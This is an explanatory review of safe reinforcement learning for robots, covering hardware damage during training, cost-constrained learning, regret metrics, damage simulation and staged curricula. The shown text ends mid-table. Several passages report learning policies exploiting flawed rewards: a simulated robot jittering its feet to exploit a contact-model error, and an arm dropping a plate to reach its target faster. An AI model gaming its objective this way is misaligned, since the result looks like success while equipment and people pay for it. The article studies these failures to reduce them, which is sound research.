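# Curriculum learning for safer reinforcement learning in robotics: limiting damage while the agent trains

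## Why a robot that learns by trial and error gets damaged

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers use it for robot skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking over uneven ground or fitting a part into a narrow slot. A physical robot finds out which actions are bad partly by taking them, and some of those actions break the robot or the things around it, or put people at risk. Curriculum learning is one proposed remedy. The robot trains in a sequence of easier or better protected settings before it attempts the final task, in the hope that most of its mistakes happen where they do little harm.

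### How one robot learns to walk

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a small four-legged robot for researchers who normally work in simulation. It weighs 1.2 kg, its parts cost about $2,200, and each of its 3D-printed legs has one motor at the hip and one at the knee. About eight times a second a computer reads an observation from the robot, which consists of 24 numbers: eight joint angles, eight joint speeds, six readings of how the body is turning and accelerating, and two that give the direction of travel relative to where the robot is facing. The computer then sends an action, which is a target angle for each of the eight joints. An overhead camera tracks how far the robot has moved, and from this comes the reward:

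$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1})^{\top}\mathbf{u}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$ and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is a vector of length one pointing in the direction it should go. The reward is the distance the robot moves in that direction, so it is negative when the robot moves backwards and zero when it moves sideways.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In Soft Actor-Critic, one of the two learning algorithms that the team ran on the robot, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the sum of future rewards. The team discounted rewards by 1% for each step of delay, so a reward twelve seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The sum does not include the condition of the legs, so a gait that moves fast while cracking a hip cover scores well until the cover breaks.

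Many reinforcement learning tasks come in episodes. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to a success, a failure or a time limit, after which the robot goes back to the start. In a simulator that reset is trivial, while on hardware somebody usually has to pick the robot up. Lupu and colleagues avoided most of this by flipping the direction of travel whenever the robot walks out of a circle with a radius of 30 cm, so that it goes back and forth indefinitely. (The experimenters still had to step in now and then to untangle it from its cables.)

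Before training, the network's weights are random, so its output is useless for walking. Soft Actor-Critic begins with a period in which it chooses joint targets at random, without using the network. This period lasts 5,000 steps by default. Lupu and colleagues cut it to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. When the network takes over, it still samples each action from a range of possibilities, and the algorithm rewards it for keeping that range wide.

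This is exploration, in which the agent tries actions whose results it does not yet know in order to learn from them. Exploration continues after the robot can walk. The team's other algorithm, SARSA(λ), picks one of eight ready-made leg movements every half second, and about a quarter of the time it picks at random. Over an 80-minute run, it makes roughly 2,400 random choices. Both algorithms produced a walking robot within about an hour.

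In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a quadruped learned to walk on real ground in about 20 minutes, but it lacked reliable balance for much of that time. At first it mostly shuffled and edged backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and only after about fifteen did it settle into a more careful gait that kept it balanced.

### What breaks

Falling is the obvious hazard for legged robots. A fall interrupts learning until the robot is upright again, and repeated falls can damage it. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) gives both as reasons for limiting how far the torso may tilt during training.

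The damage from a fall depends heavily on the robot. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls of a lightweight two-legged robot without arms, some of them on concrete, with only two hardware failures (from loose screws and glue). In most cases the robot was running again within three to five seconds. But in *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that one uncontrolled fall by a humanoid of 30 to 80 kg can destroy expensive sensors, damage motors beyond repair and leave the whole robot inoperable. They trained a humanoid to fall less destructively, using a scoring rule that weights each blow by the part's replacement cost and how badly the robot needs it. A blow to the head or hands counts 1,000 times as much as one to the shin or shoulder, and 2,000 times as much as one to the torso or thigh.

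Some physical robots have trained with almost no falls, but they had a safeguard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a quadruped with a separate safe policy ready to take over practised an energy-saving gait for 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait for 29 minutes without falling. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of balancing on two legs. The team believed the same practice without the safe policy would have damaged the robot.

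Damage also builds up without any major accident. *ROBEL* (2019) reports on a nine-joint robot claw and a twelve-joint quadruped, which two laboratories trained for about 14,000 hours in all. One site broke 19 motors in 9,000 hours and the other 10 in 5,000, or about one motor for every 480 hours. The count includes months when the design was still immature, so it probably overstates the failure rate of the finished robots. Screws also worked loose, which the team attributed to vibration from repeated collisions. On the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues found holes worn through the feet, a fractured hip cover, cracks in the leg housings and worn plastic gears. A leg also snapped during one learning run. The repair took less than ten minutes because the parts come from a 3D printer and ordinary suppliers, but few robots are that easy to repair.

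Motors overheat when they push against something that does not move, and a learning robot can easily end up doing this. A joint that follows target angles pulls towards its target like a spring. On a cheaper version of the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues measured the stiffness of that spring at about 19.5 newton-metres per radian. The motor's maximum torque is 1.4 newton-metres, five times its nominal torque, and the joint reaches that maximum when an obstacle holds it only about four degrees short of its target. A policy that chooses targets almost at random is likely to produce such errors often. In a deliberate stall test, one knee motor on this version reached its 72 °C cut-off after about 30 minutes and shut down.

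Robot arms break things by pressing too hard. If a controller drives a gripper to a fixed width and the object is thicker than expected or sits at an angle, the fingers keep squeezing. To prevent this, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) capped the grip force in *ENPIRE*, where they trained arms to fit pins into holes and graphics cards into motherboards. When an attempt goes wrong, the fingers stall without damaging the gripper, the part or the fixture.

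Danger to people is harder to document from robots in training. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by Puze Liu and colleagues, lists the safety of people nearby among the basic requirements of any real robot, and warns that random exploration can break the limits that protect them. The actual deaths discussed in the literature involve cars. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses the fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot in Florida in May 2016, where investigators focused on the lack of adequate safety measures around a system whose failures were to be expected. The Tesla was a production car on a public road and was not learning by exploration, so the crash is better evidence about careless supervision than about trial and error. It still shows that a heavy, fast machine can kill people when it makes mistakes near them.

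### Safety while learning

A robot can pass every safety test after training and still have damaged a lot of equipment while it was learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah, 2020) states that where mistakes are costly, the agent must behave safely "not only after but also while learning".

AI safety researchers took up this problem early under the name "safe exploration". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a bad experiment in a video game loses some points, while a robot helicopter may fly into the ground or end up in a state it cannot get out of. The usual exploration methods, which pick actions at random or treat anything untried as promising, make no attempt to avoid this. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because it follows one plan for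 a long time. A robot with a plan to explore beyond the top of a staircase would keep moving towards the edge, whereas random movements would soon turn it back.

The practical answer at the time was to hard-code an escape. For example, a helicopter that came too close to the ground could switch from its learned policy to a fixed routine that gains height. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They doubted it would work for a search-and-rescue robot, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. One alternative they discussed was to let the agent explore freely only where even its worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter, for example, could explore while high enough above the ground for someone to rescue it.

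In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) object that similar work on safe reinforcement learning often does not count safety during part or all of training. They add that many safety methods need a lot of extra training, which creates more chances for mistakes. In principle, a method could produce a safer robot but break more parts during training.

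A policy can succeed at its task and still be unsafe. *ROBEL* includes policies that completed the task while repeatedly exceeding the robot's limits on joint position, speed or torque. The reward alone would not have shown these violations, so later work records unsafe events as a separate cost.

### Why simulation does not remove the problem

Much of robotics trains robots in simulators, which prevents a great deal of damage because a simulated fall damages no hardware. But behaviour learned in a simulator can fail on the physical robot because the two differ. These differences are known as the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes the gap to the abstractions and approximations that every simulation contains.

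In early experiments with the Open Ant robot, the learning algorithm found that rapidly jittering the feet pushed the simulated robot forward. The simulator modelled contact between foot and floor slightly wrongly, so the policy earned a high reward for a movement the real robot could not make. After correcting the contact model, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tested ten of them, from the slow to the very fastest, on the physical robot. All ten walked in roughly the right direction, which counts in favour of simulation. However, the policy that came first in the simulator came sixth on the robot, and some of the weaker ones tangled the robot in its cables far more. This may be a pessimistic case, because the team had not randomised the simulator's physics during training, a common way to make policies less sensitive to such errors. Even so, a team that puts its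 best simulated policy on an expensive robot cannot be sure that the policy is the best or the safest one in practice.

Simulators barely model some physical effects. Lupu and colleagues mention motors heating up, and fine dust that the robot's feet ground out of a wooden floor until the friction changed. Cables and other flexible objects are also hard to model, so in *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small humanoid directly on hardware to swing from elastic ropes.

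Robots still learn in the physical world, and lately with less human attention. In ENPIRE, eight stations with two arms each ran unattended while coding agents (language models that write and run programs) tried ways to improve the robots' behaviour. The agents could use reinforcement learning, imitation of examples or hand-written control code. People first helped to set up each task, including hard limits on where and how the arms could move. Crossing a limit ended the attempt as a failure and triggered an automatic reset. In the pin task, using eight stations instead of one cut the time needed to reach a near-perfect success rate from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

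ENPIRE also shows the gap between simulation and the real world. In one task, Push-T, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents, and all three solved the task in simulation using control code rather than a trained network. Two failed on the real bench, where friction and the block's motion vary between attempts. The headline success rates also need care in a study of damage, where failed contacts with the object are what matter, because a trial allows up to eight retries and a "success" can include several such contacts.

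The hard limits in ENPIRE are a modern form of the hard-coded escape that Amodei and colleagues described, and they suit a fixed workbench with known parts. For a humanoid learning to walk, it is much less clear where to set the limits. If they prevent the robot from ever leaning far enough to risk a fall, it may also never learn to take a proper step.

### What a curriculum could change

A curriculum is a sequence of training settings, called stages, that leads up to the target task (the task and setting in which the robot must finally work). Stages can differ in layout, physics or how much they protect the learner. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) divides building a curriculum into creating the tasks, ordering them, and carrying over what the agent has learned from one to the next.

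While training the Open Ant robot with Soft Actor-Critic, its makers limited each knee to a 20-degree range, which rules out many violent movements. They kept this range fixed and did not use a curriculum. A curriculum could have used the same range as its first stage and widened it as the robot improved, with the full range as the target task.

Such a sequence might reduce damage in two ways, and Toonen and Simão hope for both. The early stages can have fewer obstacles, softer ground and smaller movements, so that the robot's mistakes cause little damage while it is clumsiest. The curriculum can also speed up learning, so that the robot reaches the target task with some skill and makes fewer clumsy attempts where they are dangerous.

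Making the first stage of training safe doesn't necessarily reduce damage later. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a robot without a curriculum makes 100 unskilled attempts at the target task, each with a 5% chance of breaking something. It will break about five things. If it first practises in a harmless stage, and the practice carries over so that it makes only 40 unskilled attempts at the target task, it will break about two. If nothing carries over, it will still break about five.

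Learning can also become faster without safer settings. ENPIRE's automatic resets put the arm back at the start of the most difficult phase of a task, for example with the pin already held over the hole. This concentrates practice where the robot most needs it, but also on the moments of contact, when parts break. Without the cap on grip force, the faster training could well do more damage than the slower kind.

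Toonen and Simão warn that an agent that trains for too long on an easy task may overfit to it and behave unsafely in later ones. A wheeled robot that has practised in an empty room is likely to learn to drive straight at its goal, and it will do so quickly even when the next room has obstacles. In the invented example, if that habit raises the chance of a breakage from 5% to 15% per attempt, 40 attempts produce six breakages, one more than with no curriculum. Limiting the Open Ant's knees to a narrow range causes a similar problem. The robot can keep walking after it rolls onto its back, but only with the full range of its knees, so a stage that rules out violent movements also prevents it from practising that recovery.

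## How unsafe behaviour during training is counted

To compare how much damage different ways of training a robot cause, researchers have to count the damage. Most of this research uses simulators, where programmers assign a number to each unsafe event and add up the numbers. The same training run can look safe or dangerous depending on what they count.

### Reward and cost as separate numbers

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost limit, $d$. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in an episode, and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the aim is

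$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this formulation as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase or standing in a marked hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and they set the cost limit at $d = 25$, so a policy may average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still count as safe.

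The formula applies to the final policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives a stricter version in which every intermediate policy must also respect the limit. This is much harder to achieve because, as *ActSafe* (2024) points out, the agent can only try policies already known to be safe.

Subtracting the cost from the reward can still leave an agent better off behaving unsafely. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a trip pays 10 and a collision costs 20. If reckless driving allows three more trips but causes one more collision, it earns the car 10 more. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the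 algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues object to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, the designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too low, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

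Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly, so using one only moves the difficulty. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach a machine a cost function by the same methods as a reward. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. If so, this would help curricula, whose stages often change the task or layout but keep the same prohibitions.

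### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method is probably the most common way to train under a cost limit. It folds the constraint into a single score,

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that is never negative. The weight plays the part of the adjustable fine. PPO-Lagrangian combines this score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy network in small steps from batches of fresh experience. Training repeats the following loop:

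1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program estimates the expected cost $J_c$.
2. The program updates the penalty weight to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. PPO changes the network to raise the score under the new weight.

The weight therefore rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The following example uses invented costs, with a cost limit of 5, a step size of 0.05 and a starting weight of 0. For simplicity, each batch is a single episode.

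| Episode | Expected cost | Weight before the update | Weight after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.10 | 1.95 |

The robot incurs the cost of 40 before there is any penalty. The weight then rises by $0.05 \times (40 - 5) = 1.75$, which helps only from the next episode on. Most of the harm happens before the policy is inside the limit. In practice the delay is longer than one episode. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their two simpler robots and 60,000 for a four-legged one, so the policy first changed after 30 or 60 full episodes.

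A higher starting weight helps somewhat, because it affects the updates after the first batch. It cannot affect the first batch itself, which comes from an untrained network. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, a high starting weight makes exploration safer but may prevent the agent from completing the task, while a low one delays the discovery of safe behaviour.

Costs also tend to overshoot later on, because the weight depends on the accumulated history of violations and responds slowly to the latest one. Stooke and colleagues saw costs swing above and below the limit, or overshoot it and settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. A larger step size damped the swings, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. They therefore added two terms to the weight, one proportional to the current violation and one that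 responds when cost is rising. This "PID" version (named after a standard type of industrial controller) greatly reduced the violations, and the second term could slow the rise in cost before the policy reached the limit. The method still has to measure some cost before it can respond.

Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym tasks with constraints, PPO-Lagrangian cut the final policy's excess cost to under 3% of plain PPO's, but earned only 24% of the reward. On the four-legged robot, its reward was about zero. Plain PPO had learned to walk there, so the constraint had in effect made the robot safe by preventing it from achieving anything.

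Stricter limits make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit at 0 instead of the usual 25, and the Lagrangian methods became too unstable to earn a reasonable reward. One reason may be that cost is never negative, so with $d = 0$ the update rule can raise the weight but never lower it.

### Stopping the episode at the limit

A simpler approach is to end the episode as soon as the robot reaches its cost limit. One of the algorithms Toonen and Simão compared is a version of PPO that does this, so its cost per episode cannot exceed the limit. There is no penalty weight to tune and no delay while one builds up. The ENPIRE workbench described earlier applies a similar rule to physical robot arms.

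Stopping works well only if the harm is gradual. If the limit is 5 and the first unsafe contact snaps a leg, the rule allows four more. It also assumes that the robot can stop safely, which an arm over a bench usually can and a walking robot in mid-stride may not. (Rescuing a robot from such a state takes a supervisor or a recovery policy, which a later section covers.)

The effect of ending an episode after unsafe behaviour depends on the reward. If the robot earns positive reward at each step, ending the episode early deprives it of further reward and so discourages the behaviour. If it receives a small negative reward at each step until it reaches the goal, ending early spares it further negative reward, and it may learn to break something quickly. Designers can prevent this by adding a large penalty when unsafe behaviour ends the episode.

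### Constraint violation regret

To compare whole training runs, Toonen and Simão use constraint violation regret, which adds up the amount by which expected cost exceeded the limit in each episode:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr]_+$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $d = 5$ and the costs in the table above, the excesses are 35, 7, 1, 0 and 0, so the regret is 43. The last two episodes were 1 and 3 below the limit. Without the $[\,\cdot\,]_+$, they would have reduced the total to 39, even though later safe episodes don't undo earlier damage.

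Regret stops growing once the policy stays within the limit, so it is a good record of the early period of training. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) expect regret to grow fastest during this period, which is also the one curricula mainly target. The next sections report how much particular curricula reduced regret.

Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. They argued that a measure of safety should include all costs, because a collision does as much harm below the cost limit as above it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also uses the cost rate, and reports fewer violations during training when the cost limit follows a schedule.

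As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the cost rate can hide a bad beginning if the run is long. Suppose the five episodes above are followed by 95 more at a cost of 2 each. The average over all 100 is 2.54 per episode, well within the limit of 5, even though the first episode cost 40 and regret is still 43.

### What regret hides

Regret uses the expected cost of a policy, and an expectation can conceal a disaster. Suppose a robot runs the same policy for ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 0 in nine of them and 40 in the other. If that sample is typical, the expected cost is 4. With a limit of 5, the regret is zero. Other measures give a different picture of the same ten episodes:

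| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Constraint violation regret | 0 |
| Cost rate | 0.004 per step (the limit allows 0.005) |
| Episodes over the limit | 1 in 10 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 40 |
| Whether the robot still works | Unknown |

The easiest measure to use on hardware is a count of failures, such as the falls and broken motors in the previous section, but it treats a stumble and a wrecked gearbox as equal unless someone weights them. Measures of the worst cases are better suited to rare accidents. A designer can limit the probability that an episode's cost passes a threshold, or limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. However, rare events take many episodes to estimate, and on a physical robot each of those episodes risks an accident.

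Some researchers instead define safety by reversibility, so that an agent is safe as long as it can always return to its earlier state. Unlike costs, this definition distinguishes events a robot can recover from, such as a fall, from permanent damage, such as a shattered sensor. Ray and colleagues accept it as a rule of thumb for some robots, but object that it also forbids useful irreversible actions. Toonen and Simão find it too narrow as a general definition, and note that a designer can add irreversible states to the cost function as one constraint among others.

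When training covers a family of tasks, cost is also averaged across the tasks. Koprulu and colleagues describe each task by its context, such as the position of the goal, and calculate regret from the expected cost across all the contexts in use at the time. If half the goals lead to a cost of 0 and half to a cost of 9, the average of 4.5 is within the limit and regret is zero, even though the robot breaks the limit on half the tasks. Because the curriculum chooses the contexts, it could keep regret at zero by training the robot only in an empty room, so low regret means little unless the robot also learns the target task.

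Finally, regret reflects the severity of unsafe behaviour only if the underlying costs do. In Safety Gym, a step has a cost of 1 whether the robot brushes a vase or rams it, so forty steps of light contact count forty times as much as a single violent blow.

### Turning contact into damage

In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) try to make the cost resemble physical damage. Their software gives every object in a simulated household, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0. An object's health is that of its most damaged part. Excessive force, heat or cold, and spilled liquid reduce health.

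For contact, the software splits each force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of each across all contact points, giving $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$. The first stands for impacts, such as a dropped plate, and the second for sustained pressure, such as a gripper squeezing an egg. The damage in one time step is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - \mathcal{E},\ 0)$$

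where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the object's sensitivity to the two kinds of load, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ determines how fast damage builds up beyond that. (This $d_{\text{mech}}$ is an amount of damage and has nothing to do with the cost limit.) The plate in their tasks has a threshold of 50 and a $\Lambda$ of 10, so a load of 60 takes off 100 points and destroys it in a single step. A wineglass, with a threshold of 15 and a $\Lambda$ of 100, is gone at a load of 16.

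Damage from heat and liquid is also proportional to the excess over a threshold. For liquid, the software counts the simulated droplets touching an object. Only one of the two simulators the team used can model these effects.

Balaji and colleagues describe how to use the total damage per step directly as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. Their own reinforcement learning experiments took a simpler approach, which Ray and colleagues argued against, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. In one task, a simulated arm starts with a plate in its gripper and has to put it down on a marked area of the counter. A completion counts as safe only if every object finishes with more than 95 points of health. When trained from scratch on the task reward alone, the arm learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to bring it closer to the target. It completed the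 task safely almost 0% of the time, compared with over 80% when the damage penalty was added.

Balaji and colleagues also applied the penalty to policies that had first learned by imitating human demonstrations. Safe completions rose from 20% to 100% when the task was moving a cup of water. They rose only from 13% to 33% when the task was putting a cereal box on a shelf among fragile bottles and glasses. In that experiment, the algorithm could steer the existing policy but not change its network.

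These percentages describe policies after training. Damage fell gradually during training, so the arm still harmed simulated objects as it learned. The result shows that a damage signal can teach a robot to be gentle. It doesn't show how many objects a physical arm would break while learning.

It is also uncertain how closely the health points match real breakage. The team set each object's thresholds and sensitivities by hand, and suggests that users set values for new objects by adjusting those of similar ones. Some of the settings look odd. For example, the robot's sensitivity to impacts is 0.01 and its threshold is 70, so a force of 1,000 along the direction of acceleration counts as a load of 10 and does no damage. A researcher studying falls or collisions would have to change these values first.

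The team did test the approach on a physical arm, with encouraging results. Over 20 trials of shelving and pouring, a policy trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 15, while one trained only on demonstrations that had caused little simulated damage did so in 3. But both policies learned by imitation rather than by trial and error, and people judged the outcomes by eye, counting a toppled bottle or water on a laptop as unsafe. The team did not compare the predicted loss of health with the force that actually cracks a plate.

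The contact formula also leaves out wear. Any load below the threshold counts as zero damage, however often it recurs, yet the Open Ant wore holes in its feet through ordinary walking. For a robot that practises for thousands of hours, the formula would miss much of the damage that eventually causes it to fail.

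## Building the stages by hand and deciding when to move on

### Learning from easy missions

Early work on staged robot training aimed to save time. In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996) taught a wheeled robot with a camera to knock a ball into a goal. The reward was 1 when the ball went in and 0 otherwise. At first they trained the robot in simulation from arbitrary starting positions on the field. It nearly always drove off the field without scoring, so it almost never got a reward to learn from, and after a week of computing it still could not do the task.

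They then started the robot close to the goal, moved the start back to a middle distance once it could score from there, and finally moved it far away. They called this Learning from Easy Missions, and a rough calculation shows why it helps. Suppose the robot has $m$ actions and needs $k$ correct ones in a row to score. If it chooses at random, it may need as many as $m^k$ trials to score for the first time. If it starts one action away from the goal, it needs at most about $m$ trials to learn that action, then $m$ more for the action before it, and so on, for a total of $m \times k$. With this robot's nine actions and a goal five steps away, that is 45 trials instead of 59,049.

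Asada and colleagues' program moved the start back when the robot's Q-values for the current starting positions had almost stopped changing. Q-values estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each state. The values levelled off after about 1.5 million and 4.7 million steps, which would have taken roughly 14 and 43 hours of driving on a real field. Asada and colleagues then copied the learned behaviour to the physical robot, which scored in about 60% of nearly 100 attempts, compared with 78.5% in simulation.

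This rule tests whether learning has levelled off. It was not designed to prevent damage, so a robot whose behaviour had settled would pass even if it still rammed the goalpost on its way to the ball.

### What a designer can change between stages

Asada and colleagues changed only the starting position. Later designers have changed many other parts of the setting:

- Hazards can be absent at first. *VLA-Stem* (2026) trains a policy that avoids collisions while following the movements proposed by a larger model. The policy starts without obstacles, then meets fixed ones, and finally moving ones that it sometimes has to wait for.
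- The goal can be close. In *CORAL* (2026), a car learning to drive in a city begins with routes of 10 to 20 metres.
- The robot can move slowly. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) has a racing car follow an expert's trajectory first, and only later raises the target speed to the highest the car can physically reach.
- The load can be light. In *S2M-Trek* (2026), a robot with wheels on its legs learns to carry loose balls on a plate, and each stage adds a ball.
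- The cost limit can start high. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) begins with no limit at all and lowers it stage by stage to zero. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) has the algorithm adjust the limit as it trains, after an initial period meant to encourage exploration.

For a robot that can break, making early training easier with a high cost limit works against the other options. Fewer hazards or a lower speed make early mistakes less harmful, but a high cost limit allows more mistakes just when the robot is most likely to make them.

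CORAL also uses looser safety rules early in training. In the second of its five stages, the car can stay on the sidewalk for 2.25 seconds before the episode ends, compared with 0.7 seconds in the last stage. The looser limit is meant to give the policy time to recover from a mistake. This is sensible in a simulator, but on a real street the car could hit someone in that time. A team that trains on hardware would have to combine a loose limit with a setting where there is little to hit.

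### Seven tasks with more and more hazards

Toonen and Simão kept the cost limit fixed and changed the hazards. They designed seven navigation tasks by hand, numbered 0 to 5 and followed by the target task. In each, a simulated robot has to reach a goal on a flat floor and incurs cost when it crosses a hazard zone. With the cost limit set at $d = 5$, the robot can clip the edge of a hazard, but it exceeds the limit if it drives through the centre of one or through the overlap between two.

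The tasks followed four guidelines from earlier research on curriculum design. Each task should teach one new skill, such as going around a hazard on the straight line to the goal. It should use the simplest layout that teaches that skill. The layouts should resemble the target task, for example by including more and more of its parts. Each task should also build on the skills from earlier ones. The robot's observations and actions stay the same throughout, which makes a policy easier to carry from one task to the next.

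Their first version of the curriculum switches tasks at fixed times, counted in epochs of 1,000 steps. The longest runs lasted 3,000 epochs:

| Task | Starts at epoch | Length in epochs | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 2% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 13.3% |
| Target task | 700 | 2,300 | 76.7% |

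Toonen and Simão chose these times after some small experiments. They looked at when the average robot stopped improving on a task and switched some epochs before that. Waiting longer would have slowed training and increased the risk of overfitting to an easy task. They gave the later tasks more time because those tasks are harder.

The first experiment stopped at task 4, which the researchers expected to be easy enough for most algorithms to learn. They trained six constrained algorithms for 1,000 epochs, both with the curriculum and directly on task 4. The six were CRPO, CUP, FOCOPS, PCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the version of PPO that ends an episode at the cost limit. They also trained plain PPO, which ignores cost, and CPO, a popular constrained method, but only without the curriculum.

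Most of the six algorithms had lower regret with the curriculum and earned about as much reward. Surprisingly, without the curriculum, only CUP and the early-stopping version of PPO had lower regret than plain PPO, which makes no attempt to be safe. On this task, most of the other constrained algorithms were safer than plain PPO during training only when they used the curriculum.

Costs at the end of training were similar with and without the curriculum, except for two algorithms whose costs were higher with it. Both had extreme costs either way (an expected cost of 15 is already three times the limit), so the curriculum did not fix algorithms that could not meet the limit without it. For PPO-Lagrangian, the comparison may slightly favour direct training, because Toonen and Simão tuned its penalty settings on robots that trained without a curriculum and then reused them for training with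 one.

They continued with the four algorithms that had done best: PPO-Lagrangian, CUP, FOCOPS and early-stopping PPO. Early-stopping PPO is an odd choice for a curriculum that aims to reduce regret, because it cannot exceed the cost limit in any episode and so has almost no regret to begin with.

### The cost spike at the start

Toonen and Simão attribute the fall in regret to a smaller spike in cost near the start of training. A robot that starts on a hard task wanders across hazards because it has not yet learned to steer to the goal, and the Lagrangian penalty comes too late to prevent this. In their plots for PPO-Lagrangian, the cost axis goes up to 100, twenty times the limit.

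Part of the reduction may come from there being less to hit in the early rooms. Toonen and Simão emphasise that the robot learns the basics of its environment there. By the time a hazard lies in its way, it can already drive to a goal, so it wanders less and only has to learn the detour.

The robot probably doesn't learn to avoid hazards in a harmless room. With the step size of 0.05 from the earlier example and a limit of 5, each batch without cost lowers the penalty weight by 0.25 until it reaches zero. A robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian may therefore reach its first serious hazard able to steer well but with a penalty weight of zero. If so, it will probably drive straight through, causing another spike, though a smaller one if each new task adds only one difficulty.

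Another weakness of the fixed schedule is that it moves a slow learner to task 1 at epoch 10 even if the robot can't yet steer, so it keeps wandering in the new task. This is one reason to test the robot before it moves on.

### Promoting the robot when it is ready

The second version of the curriculum replaces the fixed times with a promotion rule. The rule has two settings: $\kappa$, the number of successful epochs the robot needs, and $\beta$, which makes the cost test stricter or more lenient. Training starts on task 0 with a counter at zero, and each epoch goes as follows:

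1. The program picks a task from a probability distribution. In this version the distribution puts all its weight on the current task, so there is no actual choice.
2. The robot trains on that task for one epoch.
3. The program checks whether the robot completed an episode and whether its expected cost was at most $\beta \times d$. If both are true, the counter goes up by one.
4. If the counter has reached $\kappa$, the robot moves to the next task and the counter goes back to zero.

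The expected cost here is the algorithm's own estimate. Toonen and Simão preferred it to the cost the robot actually incurred, because a robot can have a low-cost epoch just by starting in lucky positions. But if the estimate is too low, the robot will move on too early.

In an invented example with $d = 5$ and $\kappa = 3$, a lenient $\beta$ of 1.5 allows an expected cost of 7.5, and a strict $\beta$ of 0.5 allows 2.5.

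| Epoch | Episode completed | Expected cost | Counter with β = 1.5 | Counter with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
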